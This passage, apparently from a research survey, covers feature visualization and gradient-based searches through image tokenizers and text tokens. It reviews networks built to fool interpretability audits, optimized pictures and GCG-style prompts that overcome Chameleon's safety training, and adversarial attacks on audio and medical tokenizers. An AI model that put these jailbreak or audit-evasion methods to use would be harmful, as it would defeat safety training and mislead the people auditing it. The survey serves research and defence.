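$$x^{*}=\frac1\lambda\,\Sigma g=\frac1\lambda\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\frac1\lambda\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

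The aeroplane in the picture is almost as prominent as the sky, so a reader would probably call this an aeroplane unit. Frequency scaling biases the search in the same way, but uses only correlations between pixels and between colours, so it makes patches smoother and does not add objects.

Weak priors have an equally serious problem. They can produce a picture with a pattern that no photograph contains, and the reader may then learn how to excite the unit without learning what usually excites it. That information is valuable to someone looking for adversarial examples, but much less useful for predicting how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs.

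Editing the picture and running it through the network again can settle many individual cases. If painting over the aeroplane hardly changes the activation, the generator added the aeroplane. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline, since any recognizable object in the resulting picture must come from the prior. Neither check reveals cues that the generator cannot draw, so a search with a weak prior is still useful.

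In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) guide the search with statistics of the features that real images produce, combined with a measure of which parts of the network matter for the unit. They report that the resulting images are easier to understand than those from earlier methods across several architectures. The method still relies on an assumption about images, but places it in the objective instead of the parameterization. If a unit's strongest cue is rare in real images, matching their statistics may hide it.

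### Do the pictures help people?

Readable pictures could still be uninformative, so researchers have tested whether they help people predict what a network does. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants several pictures that strongly excite or suppress a unit in Inception V1, an image classifier from 2015, and asked which of two new photographs would excite the unit more. The reference pictures were either photographs or visualizations made with the 2017 Fourier method.

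People chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic pictures (guessing would give 50 percent) and 92 percent of the time with photographs. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs also worked better when participants saw a single reference picture (73 percent against 65) and when the researchers used units whose visualizations looked particularly clear. Experts did no better than lay people. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave consistent results.

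The task favours photographs because the pictures to be judged were also photographs, so participants could match them by overall appearance. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test on which synthetic pictures should do better. They made two copies of a photograph that excites a unit and covered a different square in each. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more, which requires knowing what part of the photograph causes the response.

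This larger test had 50 online participants for each type of reference picture. People scored 60 percent without references and about 67 percent with synthetic ones. Photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures all gave between 66 and 67 percent. The test did not show the supposed advantage of optimization, which is that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. Both studies used the 2017 method on one old network, so they provide little evidence about generators or newer parameterizations.

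Fel and colleagues repeated the covering test with phase-only pictures on three networks and analysed answers from 174 people. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with MACO's pictures as with no pictures, and 1.9 times as high as with the 2017 method. The 2017 method gave no significant improvement over no pictures. Some participants saw a version of MACO that fades out areas where the gradient stayed small during the search, but the fading made no significant difference.

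In a pilot version of this test, participants who saw no visualizations still answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, because one of the two squares often covered only background. In the final version, that square covered another object or another part of the same object. The test still used only class units, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so a picture that lets people guess the class name may be enough to succeed. A generator could produce such a picture without revealing anything about the network's cues. The experiment also had no condition with photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO beats that simple baseline, which won in 2020.

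### Networks built to deceive the search

People may also make good predictions from a picture that misrepresents how the network normally works. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their behaviour on photographs.

Their first method adds a small circuit to Inception V1. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. A trained detector distinguishes photographs from the images that appear during a visualization search. For photographs, the circuit passes on the feather unit's activation. During a search, it passes on the doughnut unit's activation instead, so the gradient leads to doughnuts. The circuit's output therefore responds to feathers in photographs but looks like a doughnut unit when visualized. The detector was right 99.49 percent of the time. When the researchers scrambled the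 visualizations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

The second method needs no detector. It adds a new term to a unit's original output $y$:

$$\bar y=y+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\bar\Theta * x+b\big)$$

Here $\bar\Theta$ is a new filter, $*$ is convolution, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The researchers set $b$ so low that natural images do not activate the added term. Optimized images usually excite units far more than photographs do, so the optimization soon activates the term and then follows the new filter. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units had nearly identical visualizations after this change, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

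Both tricks exploit differences between optimized images and photographs, so the parameterization probably affects whether they work. A search that starts from a photograph might evade a detector trained to recognize images optimized from noise. A generator that keeps activations within the natural range might never trigger the added term. However, a developer who knew the auditor's method could prepare for it. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable auditing tool for people who did not train the model, though they think such deception is rarely plausible at present.

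They also tested an unmanipulated Inception V1. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the two sets of activations, scaled so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

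The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for a visualization of a cat were no closer to those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph were. The similarity rose in the last third, but some increase is inevitable because the search maximizes a unit in the final layer. A difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, because a drawing can have unusual textures and still show the right object. The mismatch in the middle layers is a more serious problem because these layers respond to parts of objects.

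The check applies to the 2017 method, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for every new method. A strong prior should make the check easier to pass, because the network will process a realistic cat much like a photographed cat, even if the unit under study responds only to the sofa beneath the cat. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that passing is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

Better optimization cannot remove the remaining doubt about how a unit responds to other images. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1 and a researcher knows exactly which images produce the two extremes, guessing 0.5 for any other image is wrong by at most 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could share the same extremes and behave quite differently in between.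 Stronger guarantees require prior knowledge of the function, for example that it changes only slowly as the input changes.

Visualizations of a particular network can still be useful despite a theorem about guarantees, and Geirhos and colleagues still recommend them for exploration, together with dataset examples. But Salvatore and colleagues found that a network confidently assigns a vast range of images to one class. A single visualization shows only one of these images, and the parameterization strongly influences which one.

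### Starting from a real photograph

Feature accentuation asks a narrower question: what would have to change in this particular photograph for the unit to respond more strongly? Hamblin, Fel and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. The search begins at a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximizes

$$a(x)-\lambda\,\lVert h(x)-h(x_0)\rVert$$

where $h$ gives the activations of a chosen layer and $\lambda$ controls how closely the result must resemble the original. If the unit responds to fur, the search might thicken the fur on a photographed dog and leave the rest of the scene almost untouched.

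Feature accentuation starts from a photograph, which makes the result realistic without a generator and lets a reader compare the two pictures to see what the search added. It still needs a suitable parameterization and random transformations, because gradient ascent from a photograph over raw pixels is also the standard way to make an adversarial example, and it can activate the unit with changes too faint to see. Hamblin and colleagues found that, with these in place, the network processes the altered pictures along a path like the one it uses for natural images, which addresses the main failure that Geirhos and colleagues had found.

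However, the result may apply only to images similar to the starting photograph. Starting from a photograph of a dog may reveal that a unit responds to fur but miss that it also responds to car bodies. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A researcher can reduce this risk by starting from photographs that show different subjects and activate the unit to different degrees. The researcher can then make a specific prediction from each accentuated picture and test it by making the same change to other photographs and measuring the activation.

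## Searching through tokenizers that quantize the input

When a model turns images into discrete tokens, a search over the input pixels has to follow a surrogate gradient, and the result can depend heavily on which surrogate is used. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists Chameleon, Emu3.5, AnyGPT and LongCat-Next among the models that put image and text tokens in one vocabulary. Chameleon, from Meta, adds 8,192 image tokens, and Emu3.5 adds 32,768.

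### A codebook with two entries

Vector quantization replaces each latent $h$ with the nearest entry of a codebook $e_1,\dots,e_K$:

$$k=\arg\min_{j}\lVert h-e_j\rVert_2,\qquad q=e_k$$

The index $k$ is the token, and $q$ is its code vector. For example, if the latent is a single number and the codebook has two entries, 0 and 1, the border between their cells is at 0.5. Latents below 0.5 become 0, and latents above it become 1. If the encoder computes $h=2x$ from one pixel $x$, raising the pixel from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the latent from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves the code at 0. Raising the pixel to 0.26 raises the latent to 0.52 and changes the code to 1.

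By the chain rule, the gradient of an objective $J$ with respect to the pixel is

$$\frac{dJ}{dx}=\frac{dJ}{dq}\cdot\frac{dq}{dh}\cdot\frac{dh}{dx}$$

The last factor is 2. The middle factor is 0 inside each cell, because $q$ is constant there, and undefined at the border. The product is therefore 0 for every latent except one at exactly 0.5, however much the other code would change the core model's output. Real codebooks have thousands of entries with many numbers each, but $q$ is constant inside their cells too. A pixel change of 0.16 was enough to flip the token, so a zero gradient does not mean the picture is robust.

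### Replacing the missing gradient

The straight-through estimator quantizes as usual when the model processes the picture (the forward pass) but treats the quantizer as the identity function when it computes the gradient (the backward pass). *Transformer-VQ* (2023) gives a compact formula for it, which in the notation used here is

$$\hat q=h+\mathrm{sg}(q-h)$$

The function sg, for "stop gradient", returns its argument unchanged, but the gradient calculation treats the result as a constant. The value of $\hat q$ is $h+(q-h)=q$, so the core model receives the real code, while the derivative of $\hat q$ with respect to $h$ is 1 instead of 0. Training a tokenizer already requires this approximation. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder with a quantizer in the middle, and trains it by copying the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's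 output.

If the objective is $J(q)=3q$, the estimated gradient for the pixel is $3\times1\times2=6$. Gradient ascent raises the pixel, but the real objective stays at 0 until the pixel passes 0.25, then jumps to 3.

The estimate can also mislead. *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (2024) points out that every latent in a cell gets the gradient calculated at the cell's code vector. Suppose the codes are 0 and 1 and the objective is $J(v)=4v(1-v)$, which is 0 at both codes and 1 halfway between them. At code 0 the slope is 4, so the search raises the latent. Once the latent crosses the border, the slope is taken at code 1, where it is −4, so the search lowers the latent again. The search oscillates across the border while the objective stays at 0, the best value either code can give.

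The alternative is a differentiable substitute that imitates the quantizer. The crudest one passes the latent on unchanged. If the forward pass also uses this substitute, the search in the last example settles at $h=0.5$, where the computed objective is 1, the highest possible value, but the same latent scores 0 with the real quantizer.

A better substitute stays closer to the codebook. Audio tokenizers pose the same problem, and Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, replace the nearest code with a weighted average of all codes:

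$$\tilde q=\sum_j w_j e_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert h-e_j\rVert_2^2/\tau\right)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp\left(-\lVert h-e_\ell\rVert_2^2/\tau\right)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how closely this imitates the quantizer. For a latent of 0.4 and the codes 0 and 1, $\tilde q$ is 0.45 at $\tau=1$, 0.12 at $\tau=0.1$ and almost exactly 0, the code the quantizer would choose, at $\tau=0.01$. The slope at that latent is 0.5 at $\tau=1$ and 2.1 at $\tau=0.1$, but less than a millionth at $\tau=0.01$, so an accurate imitation brings back the vanishing gradient. Prescott and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during the search.

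A researcher can also train a small network as a substitute for the quantizer. The network learns to predict the quantizer's output from the tokenizer's latents for ordinary pictures. Like a trained inverse, it may be inaccurate on the unusual latents that an optimizer reaches.

### Gradients that only seem to be missing

Researchers learned to distrust missing gradients after a series of defences against adversarial examples failed. Some of these defences added a processing step with no useful gradient, so gradient-based attacks failed and the classifier looked robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

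One of the nine, thermometer encoding, closely resembles quantization. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers designed an attack for such discrete inputs, which left a classifier of small photographs with 50 percent accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031 (about 8 levels out of 255). Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0 percent by keeping the real encoding in the forward pass and using a smooth approximation only in the backward pass.

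Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80 percent accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced this to 30 percent. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50 percent. The encoding lowered accuracy because the classifier had trained against the weak attack.

Athalye and colleagues call their general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The straight-through estimator is the special case in which the approximation is the identity function. They also tried using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, which was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective than BPDA against another.

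A gradient may be obfuscated if an attack with full access to the model does worse than one without it, or if an attack that can change the input by any amount sometimes fails. The thermometer defence showed the first of these signs before anyone had broken it. Adversarial examples made on a different model lowered its accuracy to 67 percent, while the attack with full access left it at 80 percent.

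The straight-through estimator can show the same symptom. Prescott and colleagues placed a neural audio codec, which compresses sound into tokens, in front of Whisper, a speech recognizer. A straight-through attack on the whole system produced a word error rate of about 7 percent with each of three codecs. An attack computed on Whisper alone, with a fifth of the budget, produced error rates of 9 to 11 percent through the same codecs. The straight-through attack had more information and a larger budget, so its search must have missed more effective changes within that budget.

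Their weighted average made much more progress on the objective and caused substantially more errors when the codec compressed strongly. They always measured these errors with the real codec. The attack used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, which Athalye and colleagues had found to work badly. It probably worked here because lowering the temperature brought the substitute close to the real quantizer by the end of the search.

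Keeping the quantizer in the search also matters outside adversarial attacks. TiTok, an image tokenizer, can represent an image with 32 tokens from a codebook of 4,096. Trying every replacement for one token takes 4,096 decodings, but all 32 together allow more than 10<sup>115</sup> combinations, which is too many to try. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (Lao Beyer, Li et al., 2025) therefore optimizes the latents just before the quantizer, using straight-through gradients, until the decoded image matches a caption according to CLIP. The paper reports that optimizing the code vectors directly gives poor results. This is probably because the decoder learned to handle only vectors from the codebook.

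Skipping the quantizer does less harm when the result is a decoded input instead of a sequence of codes. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) optimizes the continuous latent of an audio codec and uses the decoded sound as the attack. After ordinary compression at moderate bitrates, these attacks still worked in 85.5 percent of cases on average, while the success rate of attacks found by searching over the waveform never exceeded 26 percent.

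### Pictures optimized for Chameleon

The clearest measurement of what a substitute can hide comes from Chameleon, the model on which Rando and colleagues tested whether optimized pictures could overcome safety training. Chameleon uses 1,024 latents for each picture. Rando and colleagues trained two small networks to bypass the quantizer:

- The embedding substitute maps each latent directly to a vector in the language model's embedding space.
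- The one-hot substitute assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the language model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities.

They optimized one picture for each of 80 harmful requests and tested the pictures both with the substitute still in place and with the real tokenizer. For comparison, they ran greedy coordinate gradient, which searches over discrete text tokens and needs no substitute. The table shows the share of requests for which the model gave a harmful answer, which was 2.5 percent without any attack.

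| Search | Substitute in place | Real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, embedding substitute | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixels, one-hot substitute | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Text tokens | – | 63.8% |

With the embedding substitute, the attack succeeded for 56 of the 80 requests, but all 56 attacks failed when the real tokenizer processed the same images. The 70 percent success rate therefore measures how the language model responds to vectors that the tokenizer does not produce from these images.

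The one-hot substitute probably did better because it can output only averages of real token embeddings, whereas the embedding substitute can output any vector of 4,096 numbers. An average of several embeddings usually still doesn't match any token, which may explain why a third of the successes disappeared.

Rando and colleagues conclude that optimized pictures outperform optimized text, but this is true only with the substitute in place. With the real tokenizer, text succeeded for 63.8 percent of requests and the better kind of picture for 47.5 percent. Their best result for a single picture used on many requests, 72.5 percent, also comes from the embedding substitute. Only the results with the real tokenizer matter for someone who uploads a picture to an unmodified model.

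The lower figures also don't show how well Chameleon resists pictures, because Rando and colleagues optimized the pictures with the substitute in both passes and tested them on the real tokenizer only afterwards. Athalye and colleagues had found this approach to be weak. A search that kept the real tokenizer in the forward pass might have found many more working pictures. The 47.5 percent is therefore a lower bound on what a search over pixels can achieve, and the 0.0 percent is almost no evidence of how well the tokenizer protects the model.

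The gap also depended on how much the researchers softened the one-hot substitute's probabilities, so a gap measured at a single setting partly reflects that choice. In one setting, the pictures' success rate was about the same with the substitute (34.7 percent) as with the real tokenizer (36.0 percent). In another, it fell from 46.8 percent with the substitute to 7.8 percent with the real tokenizer.

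### Reading the objective before the quantizer

An attack can avoid the missing gradient altogether if it aims at the latents. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, look for a small pixel change $\delta$ that moves the latents $h_i$ of a picture as far as possible from their original values:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i}\left\lVert h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\right\rVert_2^2$$

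The encoder is differentiable, so the gradient is exact. The attack needs no labels, codebook or core model, which saves a lot of computation because the language model behind a tokenizer can be 10 to 100 times as large as the tokenizer. It assumes that latents pushed far enough will receive the wrong codes and that wrong codes will disturb whatever model uses them.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared the attack on latents with end-to-end attacks, which maximize the error of the whole classifier and use the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the quantizer. They built classifiers on three tokenizers and tested them on Imagenette, an image dataset with ten easily distinguished classes. With the same number of steps, the attack on latents was usually almost as strong as the end-to-end attack, though it was weaker at small budgets.

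They then fine-tuned the tokenizers' encoders so that the latents of perturbed pictures stayed near those of the originals, and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier based on UniTok, a tokenizer trained on 1.28 billion captioned pictures. They fine-tuned its encoder at a budget of 4/255, and both attacks had a budget of 2/255.

| Test pictures | Encoder | No attack | Attack on latents | End-to-end attack |
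|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | original | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Imagenette | fine-tuned | 99.2% | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet | original | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | fine-tuned | 66.9% | 66.3% | 31.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on Imagenette under the end-to-end attack from 0.0 to 92.1 percent without reducing accuracy on unperturbed pictures. Accuracy was 75.0 percent when the attack's budget was doubled to 4/255. The protection was much weaker on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

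Testing with only the attack on latents would have missed this weakness. That attack lowered the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by less than 1 point, while the end-to-end attack cut it by more than half. The attack on latents was no longer a fair test because the encoder had been fine-tuned against it. Some of the difference may come from the optimizer, because the end-to-end results in the table use AutoAttack, a stronger suite of several attacks. One of them uses no gradients, which helps if the straight-through estimate is poor.

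Even without fine-tuning, the two kinds of attack can differ greatly. FuseLIP, a model that represents pictures and text together, uses the tokenizer TiTok. The larger version of FuseLIP classified 93.6 percent of the Imagenette pictures correctly. At 2/255, the attack on latents reduced its accuracy to 70.5 percent, while the end-to-end attack reduced it to 2.6 percent. Evidently, an attack can move the latents a long way without moving them in the direction that most harms a particular model.

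### Changed tokens and damaged outputs

The number of tokens an attack changes is a poor predictor of the damage it does. FuseLIP uses TiTok to encode each image as 128 tokens. At 4/255, attacks that failed to cause a misclassification still changed 125 or 126 of those tokens on average.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested directly whether changed tokens cause the damage. They attacked four tokenizers with chest X-rays, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions. One attack pushed each latent towards the nearest border and as far beyond it as possible. A control attack pushed in the same way, but its objective did not reward pushing further once the token had changed.

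They measured the damage by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, both attacks changed about 99 percent of the tokens. The control attack lowered the AUC of a classifier that worked directly on the codes from 0.92 to 0.87, while the full attack lowered it to 0.24. The full attack moved the latents roughly twice as far as the control did.

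A plausible explanation is that neighbouring codes often mean similar things. When a codebook has thousands of entries, a latent that has just crossed into a neighbouring code's region gets a code close to its old one, which barely affects the core model. But distance is only part of the explanation. In LlamaGen's tokenizer, the full attack also moved the latents about twice as far as the control did, yet the AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84.

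The difference was larger in LLaVA-Med, which answers questions about medical pictures and uses MedITok as its encoder. At four times the budget, both attacks changed nearly every token, but 98 percent of the answers were still correct after the control attack and only 1 percent after the full attack. This test covered only one model and about 20 pictures of each type.

Damage also depends on whether a system classifies the codes directly or first decodes them into an image and classifies that. An attack that used the diagnostic labels to target classification of the decoded image reduced its AUC to 0.013 or less for all four tokenizers, so the classifier ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order. A classifier working directly on the codes still reached 0.74 to 0.78 on the same perturbed images. On MedITok, the label-free attack instead ruined classification from the codes but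 left an AUC of 0.92 on the decoded images.

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that a tokenizer's robustness has to be measured separately for each use. Their results support this, but the direct route's score of 0.74 to 0.78 shows only that an attack designed for another classifier transferred badly. They did not run a label-based attack on the direct route. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran one on UniTok with ordinary photographs, and it reduced accuracy to zero.

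The two studies seem to disagree about whether fine-tuning the encoder is an effective defence. In the medical tests, the AUC fell to about 0 for the three tokenizers with learned codebooks when Loughzali and colleagues attacked the decoded route with straight-through gradients, although the defence had looked effective before then. The fourth tokenizer, which rounds each latent number to fixed levels, kept some of its protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used straight-through gradients, but their fine-tuned UniTok kept most of its accuracy on Imagenette. They had fine-tuned on the whole of ImageNet, more than a million pictures, while Loughzali and colleagues used 128 pictures and a different training objective. The attacks also took different routes, since the medical attack went through the decoder and the other worked directly from the codes. The medical result may therefore reflect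 too little training, a weakness in the decoder, or both.

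## Searching over discrete text tokens

An image tokenizer takes pixels, which can change by small amounts even though tokens cannot. A text tokenizer takes characters, which are as discrete as tokens. No text lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "cot", so gradient ascent cannot take its usual small steps.

An exhaustive search would test every possible single-token replacement and keep the best. With a 20-token prompt and Gemma 4's vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, this takes about 5.2 million forward passes per change, and reaching a good prompt may take many changes in a row. Practical methods therefore test only a few replacements and differ mainly in how they choose them.

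### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the text search that Rando and colleagues used for comparison on Chameleon. GCG uses the gradient only to propose token swaps, then tests them with forward passes.

Let $W$ be the embedding table, with row $W_i$ for token $i$. Looking up a row is the same as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Multiplication has a gradient, so one backward pass gives an estimate for every vocabulary entry at every position in the prompt. If $v_t$ is the embedding of the current token at position $t$, the estimated effect of replacing it with token $i$ is

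$$\Delta J(t\to i)\approx g_t^{\top}\,(W_i-v_t),\qquad g_t=\frac{\partial J}{\partial v_t}$$

This is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the objective $J$ keeps the same slope all the way from one embedding to the other. GCG then repeats three steps:

1. For each position, it shortlists the tokens with the best estimates.
2. It draws a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, each changing one token, and runs the model on every resulting prompt.
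3. It makes the swap with the best measured objective.

AutoPrompt, an older method, chooses a single position before each round of tests, while GCG, the method from Zou and colleagues, considers all positions in each round. This seemingly minor change raised the success rate from 25 to 88 percent when the goal was to make a model output a chosen string exactly.

The estimate can easily rank swaps wrongly. For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings $A=(0,0)$, $B=(1,0)$ and $C=(2,3)$, and the objective is $J(v)=2v_1-\tfrac12(v_1^2+v_2^2)$. The current token is $A$, where the gradient is $(2,0)$.

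| Swap | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 2 | 1.5 |
| A → C | 4 | −2.5 |

$C$ gets the better estimate, but it makes the objective worse. $C$ is far from $A$, so the slope at $A$ doesn't reliably predict the objective there. Most of the step to $C$ is also at right angles to the gradient, and the estimate leaves out that part of the step. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes the problem as mixing direction with step size, which lets a distant token score well even if it lies in a poor direction.

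If GCG shortlists both tokens, the forward passes will show that $B$ is better. If it shortlists only the other token, it will never test $B$. A bad estimate can therefore make GCG miss a good swap, but it cannot make the final prompt look better than it is.

*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li et al., 2024) measured how well the estimated and real changes agreed among shortlisted tokens. Agreement was 0.044 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and adding a penalty for distance between embeddings raised it to 0.285. In the example, a penalty of 1 per unit of distance lowers the score of $B$ to 1 and of $C$ to 0.4, which puts them in the right order. However, every shortlisted token has a favorable estimate, so this measurement does not show how well the estimate separates the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary.

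A search can also do well without any gradient. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 text optimizers on four open language models with the same limit on computation, and ranked them by the loss they reached. The best, a variant of GCG, had an average rank of about 3, while GCG had about 4.5. A copy of the best optimizer that used random numbers in place of the gradient ranked about 5, roughly level with GCG. The gradient therefore helped, but much of the best optimizer's performance apparently came from testing candidates with forward passes.

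### Beam search and evolutionary search

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, which builds a prompt from left to right. BEAST keeps a fixed number of partial prompts, called a beam, and samples several next tokens for each from the language model's predictions. It then measures the objective for every extended prompt and keeps the best ones. With three partial prompts and four continuations for each, it would test twelve prompts and keep three.

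BEAST needs no backward passes, and its text stays fairly readable because each added token is likely under the model. But it never revises an earlier token and rarely tries an unlikely one. Beam-search methods ranked near the bottom in the comparison by Ben-Tov and Sharif, although some stopped after using less than a tenth of the permitted computation.

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) keeps GCG's swaps but also rewards fluency. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) developed it in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* for feature visualization, so its objective starts with the activation $a(t)$ that a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens produces:

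$$J_\lambda(t)=a(t)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The second term is $\lambda$ times the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's tokens. The negative of this average is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes unusual text more. Suppose an odd prompt has an activation of 10 and a cross-entropy of 8, while a more ordinary prompt has an activation of 7 and a cross-entropy of 4. At $\lambda=0.5$, the odd prompt scores 6 and the ordinary one scores 5. At $\lambda=1$, the odd prompt scores 2 and the ordinary one scores 3.

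The best value of $\lambda$ differs from feature to feature, so EPO maintains a population of prompts and scores them with several values. In each round, it creates variants of every prompt by swapping single tokens, then keeps the best variant for each value of $\lambda$. The resulting prompts approximate a Pareto frontier, where activation cannot be increased without reducing fluency.

Both GCG and EPO often get stuck. For example, when a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone usually produces nonsense, so the fluency penalty rules out the swap, even if replacing both would improve fluency and activation. Thompson and colleagues therefore restart the search periodically from a single surviving prompt.

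### Visualizing the features of a language model

Researchers usually find out what a unit in a language model responds to by running the model on a large collection of text and recording the passages that activate the unit most. One scan can cover thousands of units, so this method is efficient for large surveys. Optimization has to start over for each unit, but it can find inputs that the collection lacks.

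Thompson and colleagues demonstrated this with a neuron in Pythia 12B, an open language model, that responds to phrases such as "for example". Using EPO, they found that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and that "i.e. for example" activates it more than either phrase alone. People rarely write such combinations, so a scan would probably miss them.

In another test, the goal was to find text that pushed the model's activations as far as possible along randomly chosen directions. EPO reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens. But the scan did slightly better when only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 were counted, a limit about two standard deviations above the average for ordinary passages of the same length. EPO's advantage therefore came from text that people would be unlikely to write.

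A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so later studies mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction represents one concept. Researchers often call these directions latents, but the name "SAE feature" avoids confusion with the latents of an image encoder.

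*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reports the largest comparison of text searches on SAE features. The paper's own method, also called ADAPT, starts with several independent beam searches, then improves the best prompts with a mixture of GCG swaps and swaps drawn from the language model's predictions. It keeps the descendants of each beam search separate so that variations on one prompt can't crowd out the rest.

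The beam searches can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt. This matters because Cardoso and colleagues measured the activation at the last token. If a feature responds to only one word, a search that can only append tokens will tend to repeat that word, even though improving the words before it might work better.

They tested four methods on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The features vary in how often they are active, how many different tokens activate them and how long a stretch of text they respond to. For each pair of methods, the table shows how often the first reached a higher activation than the second.

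| Pair of methods | Features on which the first did better |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG against BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST against EPO | 50.2% |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers, while BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. ADAPT combines the two methods, which tend to fail on different features, and this probably explains part of its advantage.

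Cardoso and colleagues also examined GCG's gradient estimate on 50 of the features. The swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly through the ranked shortlist of tokens. The largest gains, though, came disproportionately from the top, so the estimate does occasionally identify an unusually good swap.

Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the useful ones had good estimates than bad ones. The estimate is therefore somewhat informative across the vocabulary, even though it barely helps rank the tokens on the shortlist. It undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

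The results of such searches depend heavily on chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt on each of 50 features, most of them difficult. The median gap between the highest and lowest final activations was 20 percent of the feature's highest activation in the dataset, and more runs would probably show a wider gap. The starting prompt also mattered. A prompt written by a language model led to a better result than random tokens in 62 percent of comparisons.

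Across 60 EPO runs on the "for example" neuron, started from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The pixel searches by Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, ended with similar losses wherever they began. A single text search is therefore a poor basis for comparing two models or two search spaces.

### Does fluency help?

Thompson and colleagues argue for a fluency penalty because fluent language is a tiny part of the space of token sequences, so a search that rewards only activation will almost always end in gibberish. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) add that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in real use and harder to detect. They also expect them to reveal more about the model's mechanisms and to represent more general patterns. In support, they cite Stutz and colleagues, who distinguished adversarial images on the data manifold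 from those off it.

Cardoso and colleagues tested two possible benefits. The first was that a penalty might help the search avoid poor local optima. They added a penalty to GCG at four strengths, and the stronger penalties led to lower activations.

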